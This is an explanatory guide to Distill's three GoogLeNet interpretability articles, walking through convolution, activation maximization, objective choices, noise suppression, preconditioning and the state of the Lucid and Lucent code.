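# Distill's Feature Visualization, Building Blocks and Activation Atlas articles as introductory texts

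## The three articles and what a reader needs to follow them

A neural network that classifies images turns a photograph into a label such as "beagle" or "fireboat" by a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in that series by adjusting them over many labelled photographs until the network gets most of the labels right. The finished network can be very accurate even though nobody knows what its parts do. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Between November 2017 and March 2019, the online journal Distill published three interpretability articles about a network called GoogLeNet, and many newcomers have since used them as an introduction to the field.

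*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 7 November 2017) examines what a network, or some small part of it, responds to. The method is to generate an image that activates the chosen part as strongly as possible. Most of the article deals with the difficulty of making these images recognizable. It credits the core idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. DeepDream, Google's 2015 software known for its psychedelic pictures, grew out of the same line of research.

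A picture for each neuron doesn't show whether that neuron mattered to any actual decision. In a post on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) named this as the important thing missing from the previous year's work. The post shares its title and date, 6 March 2018, with the Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018). The article takes a single photograph, such as one of a Labrador retriever, and shows which detectors were active and how far each one pushed the network towards the answer "Labrador retriever".

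*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, came exactly a year later. Distill's own citation shortens the title to "Activation Atlas". Carter and colleagues argue that looking at activations from one photograph at a time does not give an overview of the network, so they collected activations from a million images and laid them out on one map.

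Work on the three articles overlapped, although presenting each as a continuation of the last makes them easy to teach in order. According to the contribution notes in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Mordvintsev had built its first interface demonstrations in 2015, and Olah was already extending them in early 2017, months before *Feature Visualization* came out. Only Olah and Schubert are credited as authors on all three articles.

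### A convolutional network in miniature

A greyscale image might be five pixels wide and five high, with two black columns (value 0) on the left and three white columns (value 1) on the right. A detector for vertical edges can consist of nine numbers, called weights, in a three-by-three square with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right.

We start with the square over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, and add up the products. The left column of the patch is black and contributes 0, and the right column is white and contributes 3, so the sum is 3. When we move the square one pixel to the right, it still has black on its left side and white on its right, so the sum is again 3. When we move it one more pixel, everything under it is white, so −3 and +3 cancel to 0. The square fits at three heights, and the sums are 3, 3 and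 0 at each.

This sliding operation is a convolution, which gives convolutional networks their name. Each sum is an activation. The detector applied at every position is a channel, and the channel at one position is a neuron. This channel therefore has nine neurons, which share nine weights.

A second channel, with the signs reversed, detects edges that run from white to black. Its sums are −3, −3 and 0. GoogLeNet and its relatives set negative sums to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit), so the second channel outputs only zeros on this image. The two channels form a layer, and the layer's output is a block of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* draws such a block as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and the third for the channel.

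The next layer slides its own detectors over that block instead of over pixels, so it can combine edges into corners or curves, and the layer after it can combine those. Some layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The layers between the pixels and the final scores are called hidden layers.

The gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed a little. Brightening a pixel under a +1 weight by 0.1 raises the activation from 3 to 3.1, and brightening one under a −1 weight by the same amount lowers it to 2.9. For a neuron many layers deep, the computer has to work back through all the layers to get these numbers, but they mean the same thing. Feature visualization runs a program on GoogLeNet that keeps nudging the pixels in the direction of the gradient. In the toy case above, the same program would produce a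 sharper and sharper edge from dark to light.

At the far end the network has one score for each class, the logit. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 3 for "Labrador retriever", 2 for "beagle" and 0 for "tiger cat". Their probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the beagle logit drops from 2 to 0, the Labrador's probability rises to 0.91 even though its logit hasn't changed. Anyone optimizing an image to show a Labrador therefore has to choose whether to increase the logit or the probability.

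GoogLeNet is the same kind of network on a much larger scale. It learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it chooses among 1,000 classes. Carter and colleagues, who call it by its other name, InceptionV1, note that it won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge. After a few plain convolutions it has nine larger blocks: mixed3a and mixed3b, then mixed4a to mixed4e, then mixed5a and mixed5b. The articles treat each block as one layer and mostly ignore the several components inside it. The number in a block's name is its stage and the letter is its place within that stage, and later blocks take their input from earlier ones. A caption such as "mixed4a, unit 11" therefore identifies a block and a unit within it. In the middle of the network a block has around 512 channels, so each position in the image has a list of about 512 activations, called the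 activation vector for that position. The authors chose this network because its neurons seemed to them unusually meaningful.

### Distill, and why research articles became teaching texts

Distill was a peer-reviewed, web-only journal of machine learning. Its front page lists its dates as 2016 to 2021, though it formally launched in March 2017 after some months of informal operation. Articles could include diagrams that change as the reader hovers, clicks or drags. Reviewers used the issue tracker on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Distill published their reviews with the article. Text and diagrams, except figures taken from elsewhere, have a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC-BY 4.0), which lets anyone reuse them if they credit the source.

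Olah and Carter, who wrote much of the three articles, were also editors of the journal, so outsiders served as acting editors: Ian Goodfellow for the 2017 article, Justin Gilmer for the 2018 article and Phillip Isola for the 2019 article. Three reviewers read each one. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), the note announcing the journal's hiatus on 2 July 2021, acknowledges that people criticized the journal for publishing too many articles by its own editors, and gives burnout as a main reason for the hiatus. The volunteer editors often spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams, writing and content of a single early submission.

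That labour probably explains much of why people teach from these articles. An ordinary conference paper has to persuade reviewers that a result is new, and it can leave out whatever specialists already know. *Distill Update 2018* describes a different aim, which is to write down the intuition behind a technical idea, "the kind that teachers share with students at whiteboards". Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) illustrates the difference using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. A typical paper reports that the method gave meaningful groups under certain settings, while a Distill article on t-SNE explains where the method comes from, how its pictures behave and how it compares with the alternatives.

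Aleksander Madry uses the articles in his lecture slides at MIT, and Christoph Molnar reprints their figures in his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* and refers readers to the originals. The open licence lets textbook authors reprint the figures without asking permission. Use in teaching isn't evidence that the articles' claims are right, because a figure can be excellent for teaching a method and still give a wrong impression of the network.

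### What the articles take for granted

All three read more easily than a conference paper, but their authors wrote for people who already train neural networks. Several tools come up with a short gloss or none:

| Term | What it means | What the article offers |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The procedure that computes gradients, from the output back to the input, one layer at a time | *Feature Visualization* has only the verb "backprop", in a caption |
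| Fourier basis | A description of an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, in place of a grid of pixels | *Feature Visualization* justifies its use in a note that presupposes the convolution theorem |
| Cholesky decomposition | A way to write a matrix of correlations as a triangular matrix times its own transpose | *Feature Visualization* names it as the means of removing correlations between colours, and moves on |
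| Gram matrix | A table with one entry for each pair of channels, large when the two are active in the same places | *Feature Visualization* puts the formula in a footnote |
| Matrix factorization | Writing a large table of numbers, approximately, as the product of two smaller ones | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has a paragraph on its purpose and a footnote on the variant it uses |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Algorithms that place points with hundreds of coordinates on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close | Carter and colleagues spend one sentence on both |

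*Feature Visualization* also mentions GANs and VAEs (two kinds of network that generate images) and Adam (a standard variant of gradient descent) as if the reader already knows them.

A reader who has taken linear algebra, multivariable calculus and a first course in deep learning can read all three articles unaided. For a reader without linear algebra, Activation Atlas (2019) is the most accessible. It explains what an activation is, reviews the single-image case before aggregating anything, and compares its averaging over grid cells to a histogram. Building Blocks (2018) is manageable up to the part on matrix factorization. The hard part is the preconditioning section of Feature Visualization (2017), which introduces the Fourier basis, the Cholesky decomposition and several notions of distance within a few paragraphs. A reader who skips that section will still understand the idea of feature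 visualization but will miss much of the method.

Reading the articles in order of publication means meeting the notation before the picture that makes it obvious. *Feature Visualization* writes its formulas in terms of layer_n[x, y, z], with a four-line legend for the symbols. The picture, a cube of activations, appeared four months later in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and a newcomer does well to read that passage first. For t-SNE, the journal has a separate interactive explainer, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, which Topos Institute used as its example.

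### The code, then and now

Google released Lucid, the library used to make the pictures, together with the 2018 article. Lucid is a Python package that runs on TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. It came with notebooks for Colab, a Google service that runs Python code in a browser tab. Olah and Satyanarayan promised that readers would only have to open a notebook and click a button, with no setup. The notebooks matched particular diagrams, so a reader could reproduce a figure and then change the photograph or the layer. Activation Atlas also has a notebook that rebuilds its results with Lucid, and nbviewer, a site that displays notebooks, has a copy.

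The editors hoped readers would move easily from reading to diagrams, then to notebooks, and then to new experiments. By August 2018, Distill reported, over 6,000 readers had opened a notebook. That was around 3% of those who had viewed an article with notebook links, so nearly all readers had to learn from the figures on the page.

The *Lucid* notebooks no longer work in Colab in their original form. According to the *Lucid* README, the library does not support TensorFlow 2, and Colab users need to switch back to version 1 with a one-line command. The copy of the introductory tutorial on notebook.community's *Lucid* page has that command in its first lines of code. Colab removed support for TensorFlow 1 on 11 August 2022, according to Google's *Release notes*. A forum post by Reza_shafiloo, in *Tensorflow 1 is unsupported in Colab*, shows the result for a notebook from an unrelated course,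 which stops with an error message and advice to update the notebook to TensorFlow 2.

For a while, some people got round this by installing an old version of TensorFlow by hand, though in the same thread it worked for one user and failed for another. This no longer works either, because the last TensorFlow 1.x releases need Python 3.7 or older, and Google moved Colab to Python 3.8 in December 2022 and to 3.12 in August 2025. This conclusion is based on version requirements, not a test run. The original team is unlikely to fix the problem, since Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the Lucid repository as archived, with its last change on 6 February 2023.

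The nearest replacement is Lucent, a port of Lucid to PyTorch, a competitor to TensorFlow. The quick-start example in the *torch lucent* README loads InceptionV1 and draws the picture for unit 476 of mixed4a in a few lines, so the addresses in the articles should work in Lucent too. Lucent's documentation links to an updated Colab notebook. However, Lucent is volunteer work and, according to its README, is pre-alpha and has no connection with Lucid's authors. There is also a fork of Lucid, visible on a GitHub mirror, whose maintainer adapted it to TensorFlow 2 because of Colab's change, according to its README.

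The interactive figures run in the reader's browser and need neither Colab nor TensorFlow 1. The articles are still online, and Distill said it stopped publishing, rather than continue at lower quality, partly to preserve the journal as it was. It is unconfirmed whether every diagram still responds in a 2026 browser. A reader can check the most important one by hovering over the photograph near the top of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and seeing whether the detectors beside it change.

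## Generating an image that activates a chosen neuron

During training, the photographs stay fixed and a program adjusts the weights. Feature visualization uses much the same program the other way round: the weights stay as training left them, and the program adjusts the pixels of a single image. It goes through these steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the number to increase, for instance the activation of one neuron. This number is the objective.
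3. Work back from the objective to the pixels to get the gradient, which has one number for each colour value of each pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2 with the changed image, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the objective is high enough.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, write step 4 as

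x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a(θ, x(t)) / ∂x(t)

Here x(t) is the image after t rounds, θ stands for all the weights, a is the chosen activation and ε is the step size, which researchers find by trial and error. An ordinary training step has the same shape with the roles exchanged:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∂L(θ(t), x) / ∂θ(t)

L is the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and η is another step size. The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss, while visualization raises an activation. Visualization needs no labels, so it works just as well for neurons in hidden layers, which have no known correct values.

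The edge detector from the previous section subtracts the left column of a three-by-three square from the right. Suppose the image starts as noise, with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 in the left column and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 in the right. The columns add up to 1.4 and 1.3, so the detector's sum is −0.1. ReLU turns that into 0, and a tiny change to any pixel would leave it at 0, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. One solution is to maximize the sum before ReLU. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), where the method first appeared, also defined a unit's activation as its total input, before any function like ReLU.

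The gradient is then the nine weights. With a step size of 0.1, one round darkens each left pixel by 0.1 and brightens each right pixel by 0.1, which raises the sum from −0.1 to 0.5. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, after eight rounds the left column is black, the right column is white, and the sum has reached its maximum of 3. The middle column still holds its original noise because its weights are zero. Without limits on the pixel values, the sum would grow forever, so every version of the method needs some bound.

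In a deep network the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it in every round. For *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors ran 2,560 rounds with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. The article's first figure on the method shows unit 11 of mixed4a at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048, and it needs almost no text. Slides by Vogt, hosted at Heidelberg University, reuse these four frames beside the rule in one line, X += λ∇L. The figure can mislead a reader who is about to write the program, because the rule alone gives mostly noise. Unless otherwise noted, the article's images also depend on noise-suppressing techniques that it explains only later.

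### What to maximize

The loop works for any number that varies smoothly enough with the pixels, so the main decision is which number to use. The article lists five objectives. In its notation, n is the layer, x and y are the position, z is the channel, and k is the class. A colon in place of an index means every value of that index.

| Objective | Notation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer_n[x,y,z] | What activates this detector at this position? |
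| Channel | layer_n[:,:,z] | What activates this detector anywhere in the image? |
| Layer, or DeepDream | layer_n[:,:,:]² | What does this layer as a whole respond to? |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | What counts as evidence for this class? |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | What makes this class likelier than all the others? |

The notation specifies a set of activations but not how to combine them into one number. According to *Native Objectives*, a page of the Lucent library's documentation, the channel objective is the mean over all positions, which on a 14 by 14 grid is the average of 196 activations. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, uses a sum instead. The same image maximizes both, since the mean is the sum divided by a constant.

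A channel applies the same detector everywhere, so a pattern that activates it raises the channel's mean activation wherever it appears. The optimized image therefore tends to repeat the pattern all over, whereas the neuron objective should produce it once, by default in the centre. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective, so an image covered in eyes doesn't show that the detector needs many eyes. Channels are also more practical to visualize because a network can have millions of neurons, while *Learned Features* puts the number of channels in InceptionV1's nine blocks at a little over 5,000.

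The layer objective squares each activation, which the article doesn't explain. The slope of a² is 2a, so an activation of 3 has three times as much influence on the pixels as an activation of 1, and the strongest activations grow fastest. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that introduced DeepDream, mostly started from a photograph instead of noise, so the result depended on the photograph as well as the layer. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it look more like one, until a detailed bird appeared. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects.

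### Logits or probabilities

As the Labrador and beagle example showed, a class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same. To see how much this matters to the optimization, suppose three classes have logits of 2, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 7.39 / 15.78 = 0.47. If the image changes so that only the second logit drops, from 2 to 0, the first class's probability rises to 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.79, even though the image contains no new evidence for that class. To reach 0.79 by adding evidence, its logit would have to rise from 2 to about 3.43.

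Gradient steps will use this shortcut. At the starting point, the probability rises by about 0.25 per unit of increase in the first logit and by about 0.22 per unit of decrease in the second, so the program gives nearly as much weight to removing the rival class as to adding the chosen one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for maximizing the logit. They also tried maximizing the probability, got poor images, and took that as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because the images would also be poor if the probability were hard to optimize.

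That is the rival explanation in *Feature Visualization*, whose authors also found that logits gave better-looking images. The gradient of the probability, as Nguyen and colleagues write it out, shows where the difficulty could come from:

∂p(k)/∂x = p(k) · [∂z(k)/∂x − Σ p(j) · ∂z(j)/∂x]

The sum runs over all classes j. When the image is still noise and there are 1,000 classes, p(k) may be around 0.001, and this factor shrinks the whole gradient to almost nothing. Taking the logarithm removes it:

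log p(k) = z(k) − log Σ exp(z(j))

The last term is the LogSumExp of the logits. The image with the highest log probability also has the highest probability, so using the log changes only how the optimization reaches that image. Researchers had used LogSumExp to get around this problem with adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them). Olah and his co-authors tried it and found it no better than optimizing the raw probability.

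This negative result is only weak evidence against the idea that softmax is just hard to optimize through. The logarithm changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and Adam already rescales its steps, so the trick may have had little left to fix. The failure is also what we would expect if the shortcut were to blame, because the log probability still rises when a rival's logit falls.

Nguyen and colleagues, however, report that optimizing the log probability worked well. They searched only among images that a separate generator network could produce, which kept the results realistic. *Feature Visualization* makes an exception for this case, calling probabilities principled to optimize, so the two reports may not conflict. Recording every logit during a run would show whether the probability rose because evidence for the class increased or because evidence for other classes fell.

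Maximizing logits also has a drawback, because the resulting image may not show what distinguishes a class from similar ones. An image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" will probably activate "impala" too, possibly even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The evidence it shows for a hartebeest includes evidence for an impala. To see how the network tells the two apart, Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising one output while lowering the other.

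### Why not look through real photographs?

A simpler way to study a neuron is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the nine that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues questioned this method in 2009 because it is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each image matters. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel could be responding to the dog, the ball or both. A photograph of a ball without a dog would resolve this, but the collection may not include one.

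*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them. The loop gives some reason to believe this, because under the bare update rule a pixel changes only when the change would raise the activation. A tennis ball should therefore appear in the image only if something about it activates the channel.

*Feature Visualization* illustrates the point with a figure that pairs photographs with optimized images for four units of mixed4a. Each pair is captioned with a question about what the unit detects. The caption for unit 6 is "Baseball—or stripes?", and the others are about animal faces or snouts (unit 240), clouds or fluffiness (unit 453), and buildings or sky (unit 492). The figure teaches well because readers form a guess from the photographs and then see an optimized image that doesn't fit it.

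If even one image of stripes without a ball strongly activates unit 6, then the unit can activate strongly without one. That doesn't show that stripes explain the activation in the baseball photographs, since the unit might respond to stripes and, separately, to something else about baseballs. "Stripes" is also the viewer's word for an image with a particular colour, spacing and curvature, any of which might matter. Four units, in a layer with around 500 channels, are too few to show how often photographs mislead.

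Barnaby Crook makes a more general objection in an essay for the Explainable Intelligent Systems project. Researchers kept adjusting the procedure until it produced images people could understand, so he thinks the images can suggest a hypothesis about a unit but can't confirm it.

An optimized image can also contain things that merely accompany the object. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network to generate images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, perhaps because its training images never showed one without an arm holding it. The arms did help activate the dumbbell output, so the method worked in the sense that it exposed an accidental association the network had learned. "Cause" here means a cause of the activation, which may not be part of the object itself.

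A guess based on an optimized image needs a separate test on real photographs, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues describe. They generated images that made a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and found branches in them but no birds. This suggested that a branch alone might be enough to make the network mention a bird. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly, and the caption still mentioned a bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found that optimized images gave people no substantial advantage over photographs in predicting the effect of such a change.

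The article's other argument for optimization, that it is flexible, seems stronger. A researcher can work out how an existing image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or follow a feature as it develops during training. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives an example of a problem that a search through photographs could miss. They imagine a bug that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. The bug might not show up in the network's accuracy, and the photographs on disk would look normal. When they trained a network on such images, the optimized pictures had the swapped colours.

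### Where the method came from

Erhan and colleagues called the method activation maximization and wrote it as a search among images of a fixed overall size ρ:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

The fixed size serves the same purpose as the limits on pixel values in the edge example. They trained small networks without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine different random images for each unit and were surprised that most of the runs ended in roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, most runs no longer did, and they suspected that a unit in a high layer might have no simple picture in larger images.

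Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time. The network had learned from labels, so they knew which class each output represented. They started from a blank image instead of noise and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on large pixel values, maximizing S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class's logit for image I and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

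By 2015 the networks were much larger. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and gradually changed the image toward what the network would classify as a banana. They reported that this didn't work very well by itself. They got recognizable bananas only when they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

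## Suppressing the noise that unconstrained optimization produces

Running the basic loop on a unit in the middle of GoogLeNet produces a high activation, so the program has worked, but the image consists mostly of fine speckle and repeating patterns that don't occur in photographs. This is high-frequency noise, where frequency means how quickly brightness or colour changes across the image. A clear sky contains almost only low frequencies, while a grid of alternating black and white pixels contains the highest frequency an image can hold.

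*Feature Visualization* opens its section on the problem with enlarged pictures of noise, before introducing any remedy, and warns that carefully tuning the learning rate doesn't help. Optimizing for longer helps only a little. Some of what the unit really detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates. The contrast is striking because the reader has already scrolled past many clean images.

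### Why the gradient favours fine patterns

*Feature Visualization* suggests that the noise is closely related to adversarial examples, and some arithmetic makes the connection plausible. GoogLeNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the activation has a slope of 0.001, positive or negative, with respect to each number, then moving every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 1.5 (150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01). Hardly anyone would see the difference in the image. Someone attacking a classifier can stop there, but feature visualization goes on for thousands of steps, until the pattern covers the image.

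*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) notes that these noise patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples. We would expect this if the patterns and adversarial examples have a common source.

This doesn't explain why the favourable directions look like fine grids. The article's partial answer is that strided convolutions and pooling put checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A strided convolution moves its detector by more than one pixel at a time. Take a row of seven pixels and a detector three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two windows and the others under one. If every weight is 1 and we want to raise the sum of the three outputs, the gradient is

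1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

Where a convolution's windows overlap unevenly, some pixels get twice as much gradient as their neighbours, whatever the image contains. In two dimensions the overlap varies along both axes, so the relative gradients form a grid of 1s, 2s and 4s. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven, because it passes gradient only to the position with the largest value in each neighbourhood. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), Odena, Dumoulin and Olah traced similar grids in computer-generated images to the same kind of overlap.

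Olah and his co-authors say they don't fully understand the noise. Uneven gradients explain how a fine grid gets into the image, but not why the grid activates the unit so strongly.

If the problem builds up over many layers, units close to the pixels should need less regularization. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating network. A naive version of feature visualization gave clear pictures for early layers, while deeper ones needed several regularizers. Early layers also detect simpler things, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkerboards.

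### From no constraint to real photographs

Feature Visualization arranges the remedies for this noise on a spectrum by how much they restrict the image. With no restriction, optimization can produce any image and ends up with adversarial patterns. The strongest restriction allows only photographs from the dataset, which brings back the problem of objects that occur together, such as a dog that always appears with a tennis ball. Frequency penalization, transformation robustness and learned priors fall in between, from weaker to stronger. A figure places ten earlier works along the spectrum and briefly notes what each introduced, so it also serves as a short history of the method.

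Frequency penalization acts directly on fine detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation for this purpose in 2015. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| )

The program then maximizes the activation minus some multiple of the total variation. In a row of four pixels, the noisy pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, the clean edge 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, and a uniform row has 0. The penalty is largest for noise, but it is also larger for an edge than for a uniform row, so it discourages genuine detail too.

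In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image at every optimization step. According to Feature Visualization, this amounts to a penalty. A blur multiplies each wave in the image by some factor, say 0.99 for a broad wave and 0.5 for a fine one. Subtracting (c/2)·a² from the objective, where a is the wave's strength, adds −c·a to the gradient, so a step of size 1 multiplies a by 1 − c. With c = 0.01 for the broad wave and 0.5 for the fine one, the penalty multiplies the waves by the same factors as the blur. Blurring also softens edges. Tyka's bilateral filter (2016) reduces this softening by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, which preserves strong edges. The article rates it a slight improvement.

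The figure credits Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's 2015 work with jitter, the first of the transformations. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so only patterns that activate the unit in many versions keep growing. For example, a detector with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 gives 2 for the row 1, 0, 1, 0 but −2 when a one-pixel shift turns the row into 0, 1, 0, 1, so the pattern gains nothing over many random shifts. A broader detector with weights −1, −1, +1, +1 gives 2 for the edge 0, 0, 1, 1 and still gives 1 when the edge moves a pixel either way.

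*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, but it doesn't mention that they can also work against the correct picture if a unit really responds to a fine texture or only to upright objects. Fel and colleagues measured the loss of activation on FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a set of patches instead of sliding detectors over it). The 2017 method reached a logit of 12.4 without transformations and only 3.22 with them, although the transformations brought the images closer to real ones.

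Learned priors replace these rules of thumb with a model trained on real images. In 2016 Nguyen and others optimized the input to a GAN's generator instead of the pixels. In a second paper that year they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from images. Its corrections point towards more probable images, and the optimization can follow them along with the gradient of the activation. Wei and colleagues had used a less demanding method in 2015, penalizing the distance between patches of the image and the nearest patches in a database of real ones.

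Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but nobody can be sure which parts of the picture come from the network under study. If every dumbbell in a generator's training images had an arm attached, the generator could add an arm even if the network under study doesn't associate arms with dumbbells.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that simple penalties have a milder form of the same problem. If s(x) is the activation and R(x) the penalty, the image with the highest s(x) − λR(x) also has the highest value of

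exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor has the form of a prior probability that is higher for images with a low R. Penalizing total variation therefore means assuming that images consist of flat areas, and it produces smooth pictures whether or not the unit responds most strongly to smooth things. Using a GAN involves many more assumptions, but the penalties involve some too.

### Taking steps in different coordinates

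Another group of methods changes the gradient rather than the image. Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and Mordvintsev normalized its frequencies in 2016. Fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps pointing toward it over many steps. *Feature Visualization* explains these methods as preconditioning. According to its contribution notes, preconditioning is probably the article's biggest technical contribution. Mordvintsev found the effect, and Olah recognized it as gradient descent in different coordinates.

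Suppose an image consists of one broad wave of strength l and one fine wave of strength h, and the gradient is 1 for l and 3 for h. An ordinary step of size 1 adds 1 to l and 3 to h, so the fine wave grows three times as fast. Now suppose the program stores h as 0.1·v and adjusts v instead. Changing v by 1 changes h by only 0.1, so the gradient for v is 0.3. A step of size 1 now adds 0.3 to v, which adds 0.03 to h, while l still grows by 1. The factor of 0.1 applies twice, once in the gradient and once in converting v back to h.

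The best image hasn't moved, because a large enough v can still produce any h. Let the activation be

l − l²/2 + 3h − 3h²/2

At zero, this function has gradients 1 and 3, and its maximum is at l = h = 1. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary ascent brings both waves to within 0.001 of the maximum in ten rounds. In the new coordinates, l rises just as quickly, but h has only reached 0.14 after ten rounds. After 300 rounds, h reaches 0.99, so the fine wave has returned almost in full.

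For a real image the authors chose coordinates in which photographs are decorrelated and whitened, meaning that no coordinate helps to predict another and all vary equally. Pixels are far from this, since a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. The Fourier basis comes much closer. Fel and colleagues write the method as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the numbers that the program adjusts, w scales each frequency (⊙ is multiplication entry by entry), and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so w is large there and small for fine detail.

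The justification, given in a footnote, is that the Fourier coefficients are independent if a pixel's correlation with its left neighbour is the same everywhere in the image, and likewise for its other neighbours. Strictly, this implies only that the coefficients are uncorrelated, but that is all the method needs.

The Fourier transform does nothing about correlations between colours, so the authors measured these in the training set and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition. With only red and green, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the decomposition gives

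red = c₁, green = 0.8·c₁ + 0.6·c₂

and the program adjusts c₁ and c₂. If the gradient asks for 1 more of both colours, a step of size 1 in the new coordinates raises both by 1.8. If it asks for 1 more red and 1 less green, which is rarer in photographs, the colours move by only 0.2 each. A figure in the article compares the directions of steepest descent before and after decorrelating the colours.

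A second figure compares the steepest directions under three notions of distance. The first is the ordinary gradient. The second, taken in the decorrelated space, contains less high-frequency noise. The third uses the L∞ metric, which limits how far any single pixel may move. The steepest step then moves every pixel by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient, and contains more noise.

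Adam's first step has this form because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. On raw pixels, Adam therefore starts in the noisiest of the three directions. In the two-wave example, Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 would first change l and v by 0.05 each, and so h by 0.005. The broad wave's step is then ten times the fine wave's, rather than the 33 times plain gradient steps give, so plain steps overstate the effect in the article's own runs.

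Feature Visualization leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it hasn't converged and may just be slow. But with every other regularizer switched off, the preconditioner seems to reduce high-frequency patterns.

These observations are consistent. The example has only one maximum, so the new coordinates change only the timing, but anyone who stops after ten rounds still gets a less noisy image. A real network has many local maxima, and the coordinates can also determine which one the program climbs. If they do, waiting longer would not bring the two versions together. Running both to convergence might show whether the coordinates change only the timing or also the maximum reached. *Feature Visualization* also warns that fair comparisons are hard because the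 results depend on other settings. In 2018, a separate Distill article, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, presented the choice of coordinates as a general tool for visualization and art.

### The 2017 recipe

Most images in *Feature Visualization* combine the decorrelated coordinates with random transformations. The settings appear in a parenthesis after the figures on preconditioning, which is easy to miss and indispensable for reproducing the pictures. In each of its 2,560 steps (Adam, learning rate 0.05), the program does the following, in this order:

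1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

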